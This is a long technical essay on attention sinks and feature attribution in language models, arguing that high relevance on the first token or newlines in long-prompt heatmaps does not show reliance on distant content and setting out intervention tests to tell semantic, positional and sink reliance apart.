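The absolute value in these figures hides whether the first position supported the right token or the wrong one. The ratio counts only relevance that came directly from the first position, so any influence that passed through another token is counted under that token. Tan and colleagues call the remainder "self bias" and interpret its large share in early layers as a sign of position-specific biases. But by their formula, the remainder also includes whatever the final position carried over from its own hidden state in the layer below, which can contain ordinary information from the prompt.

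They compare model sizes and conclude that larger models rely less on the sink. In their worked example, a mathematics problem, the size of the first position's contribution fell from 0.145 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.041 in the 8-billion-parameter one. But the contribution of the other tokens also fell, from 0.246 to 0.074, so the ratio between the two barely changed, from 0.59 in the smallest model to 0.55 in the largest. In the smallest model, the first position's contribution was also negative, which means it favoured the right answer. The published parts don't add up to the published totals either, so the example is weak support for a trend with size.

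All 23 cases came from benchmarks with short prompts, which averaged 54 tokens for IFEval, 116 for mathematics and 169 for coding. They don't include the much longer GAIA2 prompts, for which Tan and colleagues give no figure. Chen and colleagues used 2,048-token sequences, but they measured gradients of the training loss, not tokens' relevance to an output. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much relevance the first token receives when a method explains one output for a prompt of thousands of tokens.

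The result of such a measurement is hard to predict. A longer prompt has more tokens that can receive attention, which could lower the sink's share, but models trained on longer contexts also develop more sinks. The number of layers through which relevance can accumulate does not change with prompt length.

A heatmap can make the first token look more dominant in a long prompt even if its share of the relevance doesn't grow. Suppose BOS has 20% of the relevance and the other tokens divide the remaining 80%. BOS then scores about 25 times as much as the average other token in a 100-token prompt, and about 3,100 times as much in a 12,374-token prompt. If the colours scale to the highest score, almost everything else in the longer prompt turns white, although the other tokens together still have 80% of the relevance.

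## What a high score on a distant token shows about reliance

An engineer who finds the first token brightest in a 12,000-token heatmap could easily conclude that the agent was using information from the far end of its prompt. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. A distant token has high relevance.
2. If a token has high relevance, the model relies on it.
3. If the model relies on a token, it relies on what the token says.

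The conclusion that the model uses distant content depends on two claims, that a distant token has high relevance and that relevance shows reliance. The heatmap supports only the first. The second is doubtful for any token, and even if the model relies on BOS or on many newlines, it is not relying on their content.

### Three kinds of reliance

A model can rely on a passage's content, on its position, or on having some token there to act as a sink. A different change to the input reveals each kind of reliance. In the definitions below, $F$ is the target, such as the log-probability of the response, and $\tau$ is the smallest change in $F$ that the analyst counts as a difference.

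A model has semantic reliance on a passage if replacing the passage with one of the same length but a different meaning changes $F$ by more than $\tau$. For example, if changing "due on 5 March" to "due on 9 March" changes the date the model gives, the model relies on the clause's meaning.

A model has positional reliance on a passage if $F$ changes by more than $\tau$ when the passage moves but the meaning of the text stays the same. Moving a payment clause from page 2 to page 9 of a contract usually doesn't change the terms, so a different answer would show reliance on position. Moving the word "not" into another sentence would change the meaning, so it wouldn't be a fair test.

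Sink dependence has two conditions. Let $F_{\text{none}}$ be the target when no token can take the surplus attention, and $F_{\text{other}}$ the target when a different token takes it. The model has sink dependence if

$$|F-F_{\text{none}}|>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad|F-F_{\text{other}}|\le\tau.$$

The StreamingLLM experiment met both conditions, with newlines as the replacement tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also concludes that sinks are "semantic-agnostic". It describes models pretrained with a particular token always at the same position. That token became the sink when it was second in the input, but when it was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token was the sink again. A replacement token therefore has to actually form a sink.

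A model can rely on one passage in several of these ways, and each result applies only to the change the analyst made. Changing the payment date may alter the answer to "When is payment due?" but not to "Who are the parties?"

### Hard cases

BOS has no semantic content, so the test for semantic reliance doesn't apply to it. Sink dependence fits Llama-3.1-8B well, because another token can take over as the sink when BOS is missing, and the loss rises only slightly. The small model trained with BOS always first is harder to classify. Its loss nearly tripled without BOS, which looks like reliance on that particular token but is also compatible with sink dependence. The token that moved into first place formed almost no sinks, so the experiment removed the sink without replacing it.

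The proof that BOS carries no information from the prompt holds only for an unmodified causal model. *BOS Summary* (2026) changes how BOS attends in a single layer while the model processes the prompt. The BOS state then identifies the current prompt, and later layers shift attention from BOS to content tokens. In a model altered this way, relevance on BOS could reflect the prompt's content.

When a newline stores a paragraph's content, the model's reliance on the newline is semantic reliance on the paragraph, because changing the paragraph changes what later tokens retrieve from the newline. Full stops can also store content. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that a full stop's hidden state summarises the preceding sentence beyond what other positions hold. A high score on a newline that stores content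 is good evidence that the model used that content, although it belongs to other tokens. Rewriting the paragraph would distinguish this from sink dependence, but blanking the newline's hidden state wouldn't, because the output could change in either case.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a newline to count characters, it relies on the newline's distance from the current token, not its place in the whole prompt. Adding a page of text at the top of the document should therefore make no difference. An analyst who reports positional reliance has to say whether the position that matters is the distance to the current token, the place in the whole prompt, or the order within a list.

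The heads that count characters use the newline as a local sink, but this isn't sink dependence, because a newline ten characters further back could absorb just as much attention and would give a different count. The kind of separator seems to matter less than its position, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads that detect line endings also work with double newlines and pipe characters. The effect extends beyond predicting line breaks, since inserting "@@" into a line could also make the model answer wrongly when they asked it which of two lines was shorter.

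A heading number is both content and a marker of order. If a user asks for a summary of section 3, the model could look for the heading "3" or for the third section. A high score on the "3" is compatible with either method, or with a mixture of both. Swapping the numbers of sections 3 and 4 while leaving their text in place would distinguish the two methods, because a model that follows the number would then summarise the fourth section.

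Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found such a mixture in a simpler task. The model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. Partway through the layers, they replaced the hidden state at the final position with one from a second prompt, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and which asks what Ann loves. The answer then shows what information the hidden state carried:

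| Information in the transferred state | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| The name in the question: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself: pie | pie |
| None of these | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2-2b relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers, and the name and the pointer mattered more. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined all three kinds of information matched Gemma's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only position reached 0.44, which was worse than assuming that every group was equally likely (0.50).

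They also added filler sentences between the groups. As the text grew, the name lost influence and position gained some, but position also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained about the first half of the list, except for the first group. In a long document, the model may therefore find items at the start or end by their order and items in the middle by their wording.

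The last hard case is a system instruction that comes first in the input, such as "Answer only in French." A high score may well reflect semantic reliance, because changing "French" to "German" should change the output. But if the model has no BOS token, the word "Answer" may also become the sink. Its relevance could then come from the instruction, the sink, or both, and a filter that removes the first token would discard all of that relevance.

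*Beyond the Opening* (2026) compares reasoning traces that begin with different words, such as "First" and "Alright", but are otherwise identical. The opening word affected later next-token predictions, sometimes beyond the first 50 positions. The positions where predictions differed most also tended to attend more to the opening word, but this correlation doesn't prove that the effect came through attention. Unlike BOS, the opening word of a trace comes after the prompt, so its hidden state can contain information from the prompt.

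### Where the argument fails

High relevance is weak evidence of reliance even for ordinary content tokens. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, scores from complete and linear methods may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output changes near the input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on a reference. It is linear if, when features do not interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own. Two widely used methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, have both properties.

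The one-feature functions $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=3x-2x^2$ show the problem. Both equal 0 at the reference, $x=0$, and 1 at the real input, $x=1$, so the feature has a score of 1 in each. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. A feature can also have a score of zero even though the output is sensitive to it.

The theorem concerns the worst case in a flexible class of models, so it doesn't show that scores are usually wrong for a trained language model. It also doesn't apply directly to AttnLRP, which has no reference input and loses some relevance to constants. In the masking test by Tan and colleagues, removing the tokens with the highest AttnLRP scores did change the model's choice. Bilodeau and colleagues sensibly recommend stating exactly which change matters and then running the model on changed inputs, which can work better than many complex attribution methods.

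Even a score that correctly predicted reliance wouldn't show which kind it was, because it combines a token's content and its position in one number. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, propose treating each input as a token paired with its position and passing relevance to both. For a model that adds a position vector $P$ to a token vector $E$, each coordinate's relevance $R$ divides in proportion:

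$$R(P)=\frac{P}{P+E}\,R,\qquad R(E)=\frac{E}{P+E}\,R.$$

Position-aware LRP splits a coordinate's relevance in proportion to its position and content parts. If those parts are 3 and 1 and the relevance is 8, position gets 6 and content gets 2. For rotary encoding, the method passes relevance to the rotation of the queries and keys in every layer. Standard LRP ignores position encodings and reportedly loses the relevance that belongs to position. The position-aware method's final score for each token adds up the positive parts of both kinds, so an analyst has to look at the two parts before that step to tell them apart. A large position part still doesn't show that the model relies on the token's position, because the output might be the same if the token moved.

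For each kind of token, the table shows where the argument from a high relevance score to reliance on distant content fails, and what evidence would support that conclusion.

| Token | Where the argument fails | What would rescue it |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | The token has no content | Nothing in an unmodified causal model |
| Newline that stores a paragraph | The content belongs to the paragraph | The output changes when the paragraph changes |
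| Newline used for counting | The model relies on its position | Nothing, although moving the newline can establish positional reliance |
| Heading number | The model may use the order of the sections | The output follows the number when two headings swap numbers |
| System instruction in first place | Its first token may owe its score to being a sink | The output changes when the instruction changes |
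| Digit that has become a secondary sink | The token looks like content but may act as a sink | The output changes when the digit changes |

The model may really rely on the stored paragraph and the system instruction, even though the argument for that conclusion is faulty. An analyst who dismissed every high-scoring newline as a sink would make the opposite mistake and miss real reliance on distant text.

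### Why long prompts make the error worse

Analysts sometimes want to summarise how far back a model looks. One way is to average the distance to every token, weighted by relevance. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, suppose the first token has a share $p$ of the relevance and the rest of the relevance lies $m$ tokens back on average. Measured from the final position, the mean distance is

$$\bar d=p\,(T-1)+(1-p)\,m.$$

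With $T=12{,}374$, $p=0.3$ and $m=50$, the mean distance is $0.3\times12{,}373+0.7\times50\approx3{,}750$ tokens. Without the first token, it is 50. The relevance of the other tokens is the same in both calculations, but the first result suggests that the model relies on text thousands of tokens back, and the second that it uses the last few sentences.

The error grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. In the table, the other relevance stays at an average of 50 tokens back.

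| Prompt length | Mean distance if the first token has 30% | Mean distance if it has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 335 | 59 |
| 12,374 | 3,747 | 173 |
| 100,000 | 30,035 | 1,049 |

In the 12,374-token prompt, a share of 0.4% doubles the mean. A sink that hardly shows on a heatmap can therefore dominate the mean. Someone comparing two models or two prompts could also mistake a difference in sink strength or prompt length for a difference in the use of distant text.

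Leaving out the first token doesn't turn the average into a measure of reliance, because it still describes only where the remaining relevance lies. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) offers a more direct measure. It compares a candidate token's probability given the full text with its probability given only the most recent part:

$$\Delta p(t)=p(t\mid\text{full text})-p(t\mid\text{recent text}).$$

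A large positive value means the distant text made the token more likely. The shortened text has its own first token, which can usually act as the sink, so the difference should mostly reflect the missing text. This measure doesn't show which distant passage mattered, or whether the model relied on its content or its position.

Colour scaling can also hide relevance. If the colours scale to a first token with 30% of the relevance and there are 255 shades above white, another token in the 12,374-token prompt needs about 21 times the average share of the tokens after the first to look different from white. Tool descriptions with hundreds of tokens could together have half of all the relevance and still look white.

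Scaling to the strongest content token, as Tan and colleagues do, makes the content tokens visible but hides their total relevance. The strongest one appears in full colour whether it has 20% of the relevance or 0.02%.

### LongAttn

Attention distance has a practical use in choosing training data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LongAttn*, wanted to find texts in which distant parts depend on one another, so that training on them would improve a model's handling of long inputs. They cut books, code and scientific papers into pieces of $L=32{,}768$ tokens and measured how much attention goes at least $k=8{,}192$ tokens back:

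$$DS=\frac1L\sum_{n=k+1}^{L}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n-k}\alpha_{nj}.$$

A sink would distort this measure. If a layer spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, every text would score about 0.40. If each position instead gave 80% of its attention to the first token and the rest to its neighbours, every text would score 0.60. The second layer would seem to have more long-range dependence, although nearly all its attention to other tokens is local.

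Wu and colleagues avoid most of this by using only the first layer of LLaMA-3.1. They chose it because it takes about a thirty-second of the computing time and because, they say, deeper layers favour the initial tokens whether or not they are relevant. They also lower a text's score when its long-range attention is very uneven, so that a few tokens with very high attention can't dominate the score. Without this correction, the trained model's average on a set of retrieval tests fell from 80.8 to 78.3 with 3 billion training tokens, but only from 82.3 to 82.1 with 5 billion.

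Even the first layer can contain sinks. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer and usually attends to BOS. Using this layer also limits what the measure can detect. The layer's queries and keys come from each token's starting vector, before any information has moved between positions, so its attention weights depend only on which tokens the text contains and how far apart they are. If page 40 answers a question from page 2 in completely different words, these weights can't reflect the connection.

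The score still works fairly well as a filter for training data. The table shows averages on the retrieval tests after training on 5 billion tokens. ProLong is an earlier method that measures dependence between segments of text by how much one helps predict another.

| How the training texts were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 78.2 |
| ProLong | 81.2 |
| LongAttn with the 8-billion-parameter model | 82.3 |
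| LongAttn with the 70-billion-parameter model | 85.2 |

LongAttn's advantage over ProLong is less consistent than the table suggests. With 1 billion and 10 billion training tokens, LongAttn with the smaller model scored 0.2 points below ProLong. The results support LongAttn as a way to choose useful training texts, but they don't show that the model that scored the texts relied on their distant content. The model doesn't need to rely on that content for the method to choose useful texts.

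### A mathematics failure attributed to BOS

By contrast, Tan and colleagues made a claim about the model itself when they traced a mathematics failure to BOS. BOS had most of the relevance and the reasoning in the prompt had very little, so they argued that the model had not misread the logical steps but was inherently predisposed toward the wrong token, and that this predisposition suppressed the evidence from the reasoning. Qwen3 has no BOS token, so "BOS" here means the token at the first position. In the chat prompts they print in full, the first token is the template marker that opens the user's turn, and its hidden state is also the same for every prompt.

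A constant state can carry a real bias. Consider only the direct path from one head to the output, and let $c$ be the amount by which the first token's value vector favours the wrong token over the right one. The head then adds

$$\alpha(X)\,c$$

to the difference between the two logits, where $\alpha(X)$ is the attention that the final position gives to the first token in prompt $X$. For a given pair of candidate tokens, $c$ is almost the same in every prompt, apart from the final rescaling. If it is positive, the head always pushes toward the wrong token. The finding by Sun and colleagues that massive activations work as fixed biases makes such a push plausible. The contrastive target helps too, since it already excludes anything that raised both logits equally.

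The push always has the same direction, but its size depends on the prompt. If $c=2$, the head adds 1.8 when the first token receives 90% of the attention and 0.6 when it receives 30%. The text of the mathematics problem could cause this difference of 1.2 by determining how much attention is left for the first token. AttnLRP passes part of this effect back to the text through the queries, but the part that goes through the value vector stays with the first token. So what looks like a predisposition could partly be a response to the problem.

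The first token may also have high relevance because the model needs a sink to process the prompt at all. If so, a large effect from removing the sink would not show that the sink favours a particular answer. The experiments by Sun and colleagues indicate that the massive activations act as a constant, but that some models need this constant for far more than the choice between two tokens.

A constant also can't explain by itself why the model failed on this problem and not on others. It could explain a default preference that the reasoning in the prompt was too weak to overcome. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it implies that the first position would also push toward the same wrong token in other prompts, and Tan and colleagues don't report this comparison. In their other mathematics example, the first position favoured the right token in the smallest model. That example had different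 candidate tokens, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it is evidence against a general tendency of the first position to cause errors.

The claim that the predisposition suppressed the evidence needs even more support, because low relevance from the reasoning steps could mean that the model never computed the right intermediate result, that the result had little effect on these two tokens, or that positive and negative contributions cancelled. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining numerical errors may require tracing individual neurons.

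How a developer would try to fix the model depends on which of these readings they accept. Tan and colleagues recommend correcting failure-inducing biases in the last six to eight layers, for example by editing activations or removing heads. That could work if the first position carries a bias toward the wrong token. But if its relevance comes mostly from its role as a sink, the same edit could disrupt unrelated predictions without fixing the mathematical error.

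## Interventions that separate semantic from positional reliance

A developer has to change the input or the computation and rerun the model to find out whether the first position contributed to a wrong answer or only served as an attention sink. The same kind of test is needed to find out whether a newline stores information about a paragraph. Most changes disturb several things at once, so what a result shows depends on what the test holds fixed.

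Each test compares two runs with the same target, such as the log-probability of the original answer. Recomputing the heatmap after the change also helps. If the newlines on page one have the same relevance after unrelated text replaces the page, that relevance probably didn't come from the meaning of the original text.

### Changing the input

Deleting a token is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret because a large effect could come from any of several changes. Deletion removes the token's meaning and any information stored at its position, takes away a possible sink, and moves every later token one position earlier. If the deleted token is BOS, the next token moves into first place and may become the sink. If it is a newline, two lines merge, and a model that counts characters from the last newline gets a different count.

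Replacing a token with a different one keeps the prompt's length and all other tokens' positions the same. Xiao and colleagues ran this test by replacing a book's opening tokens with newlines. If a substitution at the first position does no harm, the model didn't need that particular token. The same result is weaker evidence in the body of a prompt, because a semicolon that replaces a newline still follows the same paragraph and can store the same summary. The output may therefore stay the same even if the model was using what the newline stored.

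An analyst can keep the possible sinks (BOS, the template tokens and every newline) in place and replace the distant text between them with unrelated text of equal length. Any summary stored at a newline also changes, because the model computes it from the new text. A large effect therefore suggests semantic reliance on the replaced text, but doesn't show which passage matters. Unrelated text may also distract the model, so text on the same subject without the decisive fact is a better replacement.

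Changing one fact is a more specific intervention. If "30 days" becomes "60 days" and the answer changes from 30 to 60, general disruption is unlikely to be the reason, since it probably wouldn't produce exactly the new number. The text also stays ordinary and keeps the same length and layout.

Moving a passage or adding padding tests positional reliance. Moving a clause to a later page changes its distance from both the start of the input and a question at the end. Inserting 500 tokens of neutral text between BOS and the document puts every clause 500 tokens further from the start but leaves its distance from the question unchanged. After either change, a new heatmap shows whether a high score followed the token or stayed at the position.

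Attention sinks may depend on both the BOS token and the first position. When Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to position 16, sinks formed both there and at the first position. Relevance might be divided between the two positions differently from attention.

A score can also favour a position because of the attribution method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels, so neither the kind of token nor its position could help predict the label. On sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients still strongly favoured the start of the input. Integrated gradients spread its top scores more evenly over positions but favoured full stops over commas. The two methods gave different results for the same classifiers, so at least part of the pattern came from the methods. These patterns aren't necessarily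 errors, though, because a classifier may depend on position even when that doesn't help it. The models were encoders with no causal mask, so the size of the effect may be very different in a language model. Subtracting the scores for a neutral question is a similar check for long prompts.

### Blocking attention

Blocking attention leaves the input unchanged. The analyst stops some later positions from attending to a token and checks whether the answer changes. For a sink, it matters whether the block comes before or after the softmax. Suppose the first token gets 90% of a head's attention. Setting that weight to zero after the softmax removes only $\alpha_{i1}v_1$ from the head's output, which is a short vector. Masking the token before the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1 again:

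$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i1}}\qquad (j>1).$$

If a head gives the first token 90% of its attention, masking that token before the softmax makes every other weight ten times as large. A head that contributed little then adds ten times as much content from the other tokens. If this masking ruins an answer but zeroing the first token's weight after the softmax hardly affects it, the model needed the first token mainly to absorb attention.

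Blocking a single layer is often not enough, because information can reach the answer by another route. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) therefore blocks the last two layers together to test whether critical information reaches the final position from a set of earlier tokens. The model in that study solves a symbolic reasoning problem in several steps.

Blocking a connection can also disrupt the model regardless of what information the connection carried. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for this by comparing each block with blocks of other connections in the same layers. In its task, the model chooses among options, each with a marker, a name and a description. The blocks test, for example, whether information reaches the marker from the option's name or from its description. They cover every head, in windows of four consecutive layers or in all layers. For a newline in a long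 prompt, a suitable control would be to block another newline that receives about as much attention.

### Tracing relevance down through the layers

A layer-by-layer relevance map may help distinguish semantic from positional reliance without changing the prompt. Relevance on the first token stays there because the causal mask prevents that token from drawing on later ones. If a newline stores a clause's content, its relevance should move to the clause's words in the layers where the newline gathered that content. This prediction is an inference, since the closest evidence comes from experiments that swapped hidden states and did not compute relevance.

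When Chauhan and colleagues swapped in a full stop's hidden state from another prompt, the effect peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. Swapping the words of the first sentence often made the model answer from the other prompt in the earliest layers, but this effect had dropped sharply by layer 4 in both models. This suggests that the sentence's content had moved to the full stop by then. Relevance traced downward should move off the full stop at about the same depth.

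Relevance moving from a newline to earlier words doesn't prove that the newline stored information, because some relevance can move this way whenever a newline attends to earlier tokens. A secondary sink that forms in layer 22 behaved like an ordinary newline in the layers below, so its relevance can also reach earlier words. When a newline does store information, part of the relevance that leaves it will end up on BOS. An analyst still has to change the clause to find out whether its content mattered.

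### What each test should show

The table gives the expected results for a token or passage with a single role. Real tokens can have several.

| Test | Sink at the first position | Newline that stores a paragraph | Newline that marks position | Clause that supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Little change if the next token becomes a sink, otherwise broad damage | Some loss, unless nearby tokens store the same content | The count changes | The answer changes |
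| Substitute another token or passage | Little change if the substitute becomes a sink | Little change if the substitute stores the same content | The count changes, unless the substitute also separates lines | The answer changes |
| Keep the delimiters and replace the distant text | No change | The answer changes | No change if the lines keep their lengths | The answer changes |
| Change one fact | No change | The answer follows the new fact | No change | The answer follows the new fact |
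| Move it or pad before it | Relevance stays at the first position, follows BOS, or both | Relevance moves with the paragraph | The output changes if the distance to the current token changes | Relevance moves with the clause |
| Block attention to it | Broad damage if the block comes before the softmax | The stored fact is lost | The count is lost | The answer is lost, unless a store also holds it |
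| Trace relevance toward the input | It stays | It moves to the paragraph's words | It mostly stays | It mostly stays on the clause's words |

Replacing the distant text and changing one fact are the interventions that most clearly separate semantic reliance from the other kinds. Neither can distinguish a token that stores a clause's content from the clause itself, because changing the clause's words affects both. Distinguishing them requires blocking attention or tracing the information layer by layer.

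### A worked example

Suppose a contract of 8,000 tokens says on its first page, "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice." At the end of the prompt, a user asks how many days' notice is needed, and the model answers "30" with a probability of 0.90. An explanation assigns 35% of the relevance to BOS, 6% to the newline after the clause, and 4% to the clause itself. The contract and all the numbers are invented.

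| Change | Probability of "30" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A full stop replaces BOS | 0.89 |
| A semicolon replaces the newline after the clause | 0.89 |
| Unrelated text replaces the first page, with the same newlines | 0.15 |
| "60" replaces "30" in the clause | 0.03 |
| The clause moves to page 9 | 0.88 |
| Later tokens can't attend to the clause, except the newline after it | 0.71 |
| Later tokens can't attend to that newline | 0.86 |
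| Later tokens can't attend to either | 0.16 |

After the change to "60", the model answers "60" with a probability of 0.88. Together with the small effect of moving the clause, this shows that the model relies on the clause's content and hardly at all on its position. The model relies on the clause from almost 8,000 tokens away, although the clause has only 4% of the relevance.

The number can reach the answer directly from the clause or through the newline. When later tokens can't attend to the clause, the answer keeps most of its probability because the newline can still attend to the clause and pass the number on. Blocking attention to the newline alone has little effect because later tokens can attend to the clause directly. Blocking both lowers the probability to about what it is without the clause. The probability doesn't fall to zero, perhaps because 30 days is a common notice period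 and so a reasonable guess.

BOS has the largest share of the relevance, but replacing it barely changes the answer. This is consistent with sink dependence but doesn't establish it, since the model might not need a sink for this answer. The engineer would also have to disable the sink without providing another, for example by masking BOS before the softmax in every head. If this answer and answers to unrelated questions then broke down, the model would meet both conditions for sink dependence.

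If the model still answered "30" after the change to "60", the same heatmap would support a different conclusion. The model might have taken the number from elsewhere in the contract or inferred it from other contracts in its training data.

### Experiments on long texts

Researchers shuffled and replaced distant text before transformers became the standard design. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) studies LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The LSTM used about 200 tokens of context, but shuffling or reversing the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference to its predictions. The study also replaced that distant text with random sequences of the same length to check whether the model was ignoring it altogether.

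Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, applied similar tests to the Routing Transformer, a 490-million-parameter model that reads up to 8,192 tokens. They used books published before 1919 and measured perplexity on ten tokens near the end of each input. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 tokens hardly changed overall perplexity as long as the most recent 2,000 stayed intact, and shuffling lowered it slightly.

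The model relied on distant text in some cases, but the average effect of shuffling thousands of tokens concealed this. In one book, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V", and the previous chapter title was 2,300 tokens back. When Sun and colleagues changed that title from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" rose by more than 10, which means its probability fell more than a thousandfold. Such cases may have been rare partly because only the model's top two layers could select distant tokens by their content.

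O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, measured how much of the benefit of extra context survives a given change. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on Wikipedia articles, with 512 tokens of altered text before the unaltered text. For each alteration they trained a separate model on text altered in the same way. If $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the original extra text, $L_{\text{none}}$ the loss without it and $L_{\text{alt}}$ the loss with the altered version, the share of usable information that the alteration removes is

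$$\frac{L_{\text{alt}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}.$$

The table shows this share for predictions at two distances from the altered text.

| Change to the extra text | First 256 tokens after it | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace it with the preceding 512 tokens of the article | 55% | 69% |
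| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

The replacement text came from the same article, so it usually had a similar topic. Using it still removed more than half of the benefit, which suggests that the models relied on more than the topic. These losses are shares of a small benefit, though, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Shuffling looks much more harmful here than in the Routing Transformer partly because researchers measured its effect there on total perplexity, and partly because the altered text here was much closer to the predictions.

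The more recent *Short-Context Dominance* measures how much of the latest text a model needs to make the same prediction as it does from the full text. It uses Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, and considers only next words that the model predicted correctly, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up. The visible window starts with the last 32 tokens and grows until the model makes the same prediction by that margin. The full text stays in the input and an attention mask hides the part outside the window, so positions don't change. In government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens.

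The mask hides BOS along with the distant text, and another token may not always take over as the sink. But a missing sink would make short windows perform worse, so it can't explain why they did so well.

Selecting only confident, correct predictions probably favours easy words, which can be predicted from recent text. Models needed more context when *Short-Context Dominance* compared entire probability distributions instead of the top token, and still more with a stricter threshold. How often a model appears to rely on distant text therefore depends on how small a change in its prediction counts as reliance. Even on the original measure, 20% to 25% of predictions needed more than 96 tokens of context, and answers to questions about a contract's first page are likely to be among them.

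*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) returns to shuffling, using language models to study text. At each of 12 context lengths, from zero to 1,024 tokens, it compares predictions from the preceding text in its original order with predictions from the same tokens in random order. The difference isolates the benefit of word order. Both versions have a first token and contain the same newlines, so most of the benefit of having a sink should cancel out. The study uses one random order per case and repeats the analysis with 20 to check how much the choice of order affects the results.

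### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to deletion is that it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. The model may fail because the input is strange, even if it wasn't using the deleted tokens' meaning or any information stored at them.

BOS is the clearest example. Deleting it does damage because the input no longer matches what the model saw in training. Deleting BOS nearly tripled the loss of the small model that was trained with BOS always first. But a model that Barbero and colleagues trained without a fixed BOS had a loss of only 2.70 on text without BOS, about the same as the first model had with BOS in place. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues compared pretraining with and without BOS, scores on six benchmarks differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, and by at most 1.1 after five times as much training.

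For punctuation, the best evidence comes from O'Connor and Andreas. One of their alterations removed all punctuation and function words from the extra text, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A model trained on this altered text made slightly better predictions than one trained on the full text, perhaps because it overfitted less. When the same kind of deletion was applied only at test time, a model's predictions got clearly worse. This model lost no more information than the one trained on altered text, so much of the damage must have come from the unfamiliar input.

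Lower accuracy after deleting punctuation is therefore weaker evidence that punctuation acts as memory. Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to make deletion safer by having GPT-4o remove only punctuation and function words whose loss would not change the meaning. Accuracy on BABILong-4k still fell by 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points. For Mistral and Qwen, this selective deletion lowered accuracy slightly more than removing all punctuation and common function words. If lost memory were the whole explanation, removing fewer tokens should have done less harm. The differences are small (0.2 and 1.4 points), but they fit the objection better than the memory explanation.

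Zeroing hidden states can produce even stranger results. Chauhan and colleagues zeroed the full stops at layer 4 of GPT-2 and kept the question mark. Accuracy was high when they also zeroed most of the other tokens, and it fell as they restored more of them. They suggest that the other tokens diluted the question mark. Whatever the cause, a low score after zeroing a token doesn't mean that the token held the missing information.

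### Less disruptive tests

Training a model on altered text removes the mismatch but produces a different model. A model that never sees commas may learn to store its summaries at verbs. The experiments by O'Connor and Andreas therefore show what information a model can use after training on altered text, not which tokens an existing model relies on.

Substitution keeps the model the same and the input closer to ordinary text, but it isn't neutral either. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) compares newlines and spaces as delimiters in a dictionary lookup task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measures the importance of the requested key relative to the other keys by removing parts of the input, and this relative importance differed between the two delimiters ($t=15.59$, $p<0.001$). Replacing a newline can therefore change how a model finds content elsewhere in the input.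 Trying several substitutes would show whether an effect depends on a particular substitute.

Researchers can also replace a hidden state with its average over many texts, as Tigges and colleagues did with commas. This keeps what all commas have in common and removes what is specific to each text, so it is a good test of whether a token stores information about the text. It can't test BOS, because the BOS state is already the same in every prompt and averaging doesn't change it. For other tokens, the average may be a state that the model never produces.

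A further problem is that some tests of attribution methods keep more of the text for methods with higher average scores. To check whether high-scoring tokens matter, these tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score and set the vectors of the others to zero. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better, 0.132 against 0.089, on a test of whether the kept words preserve the output.

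Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 have an average of 0.25. With $\alpha=0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.4. We can then compare them fairly with scores from another method that already average 0.4. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change.

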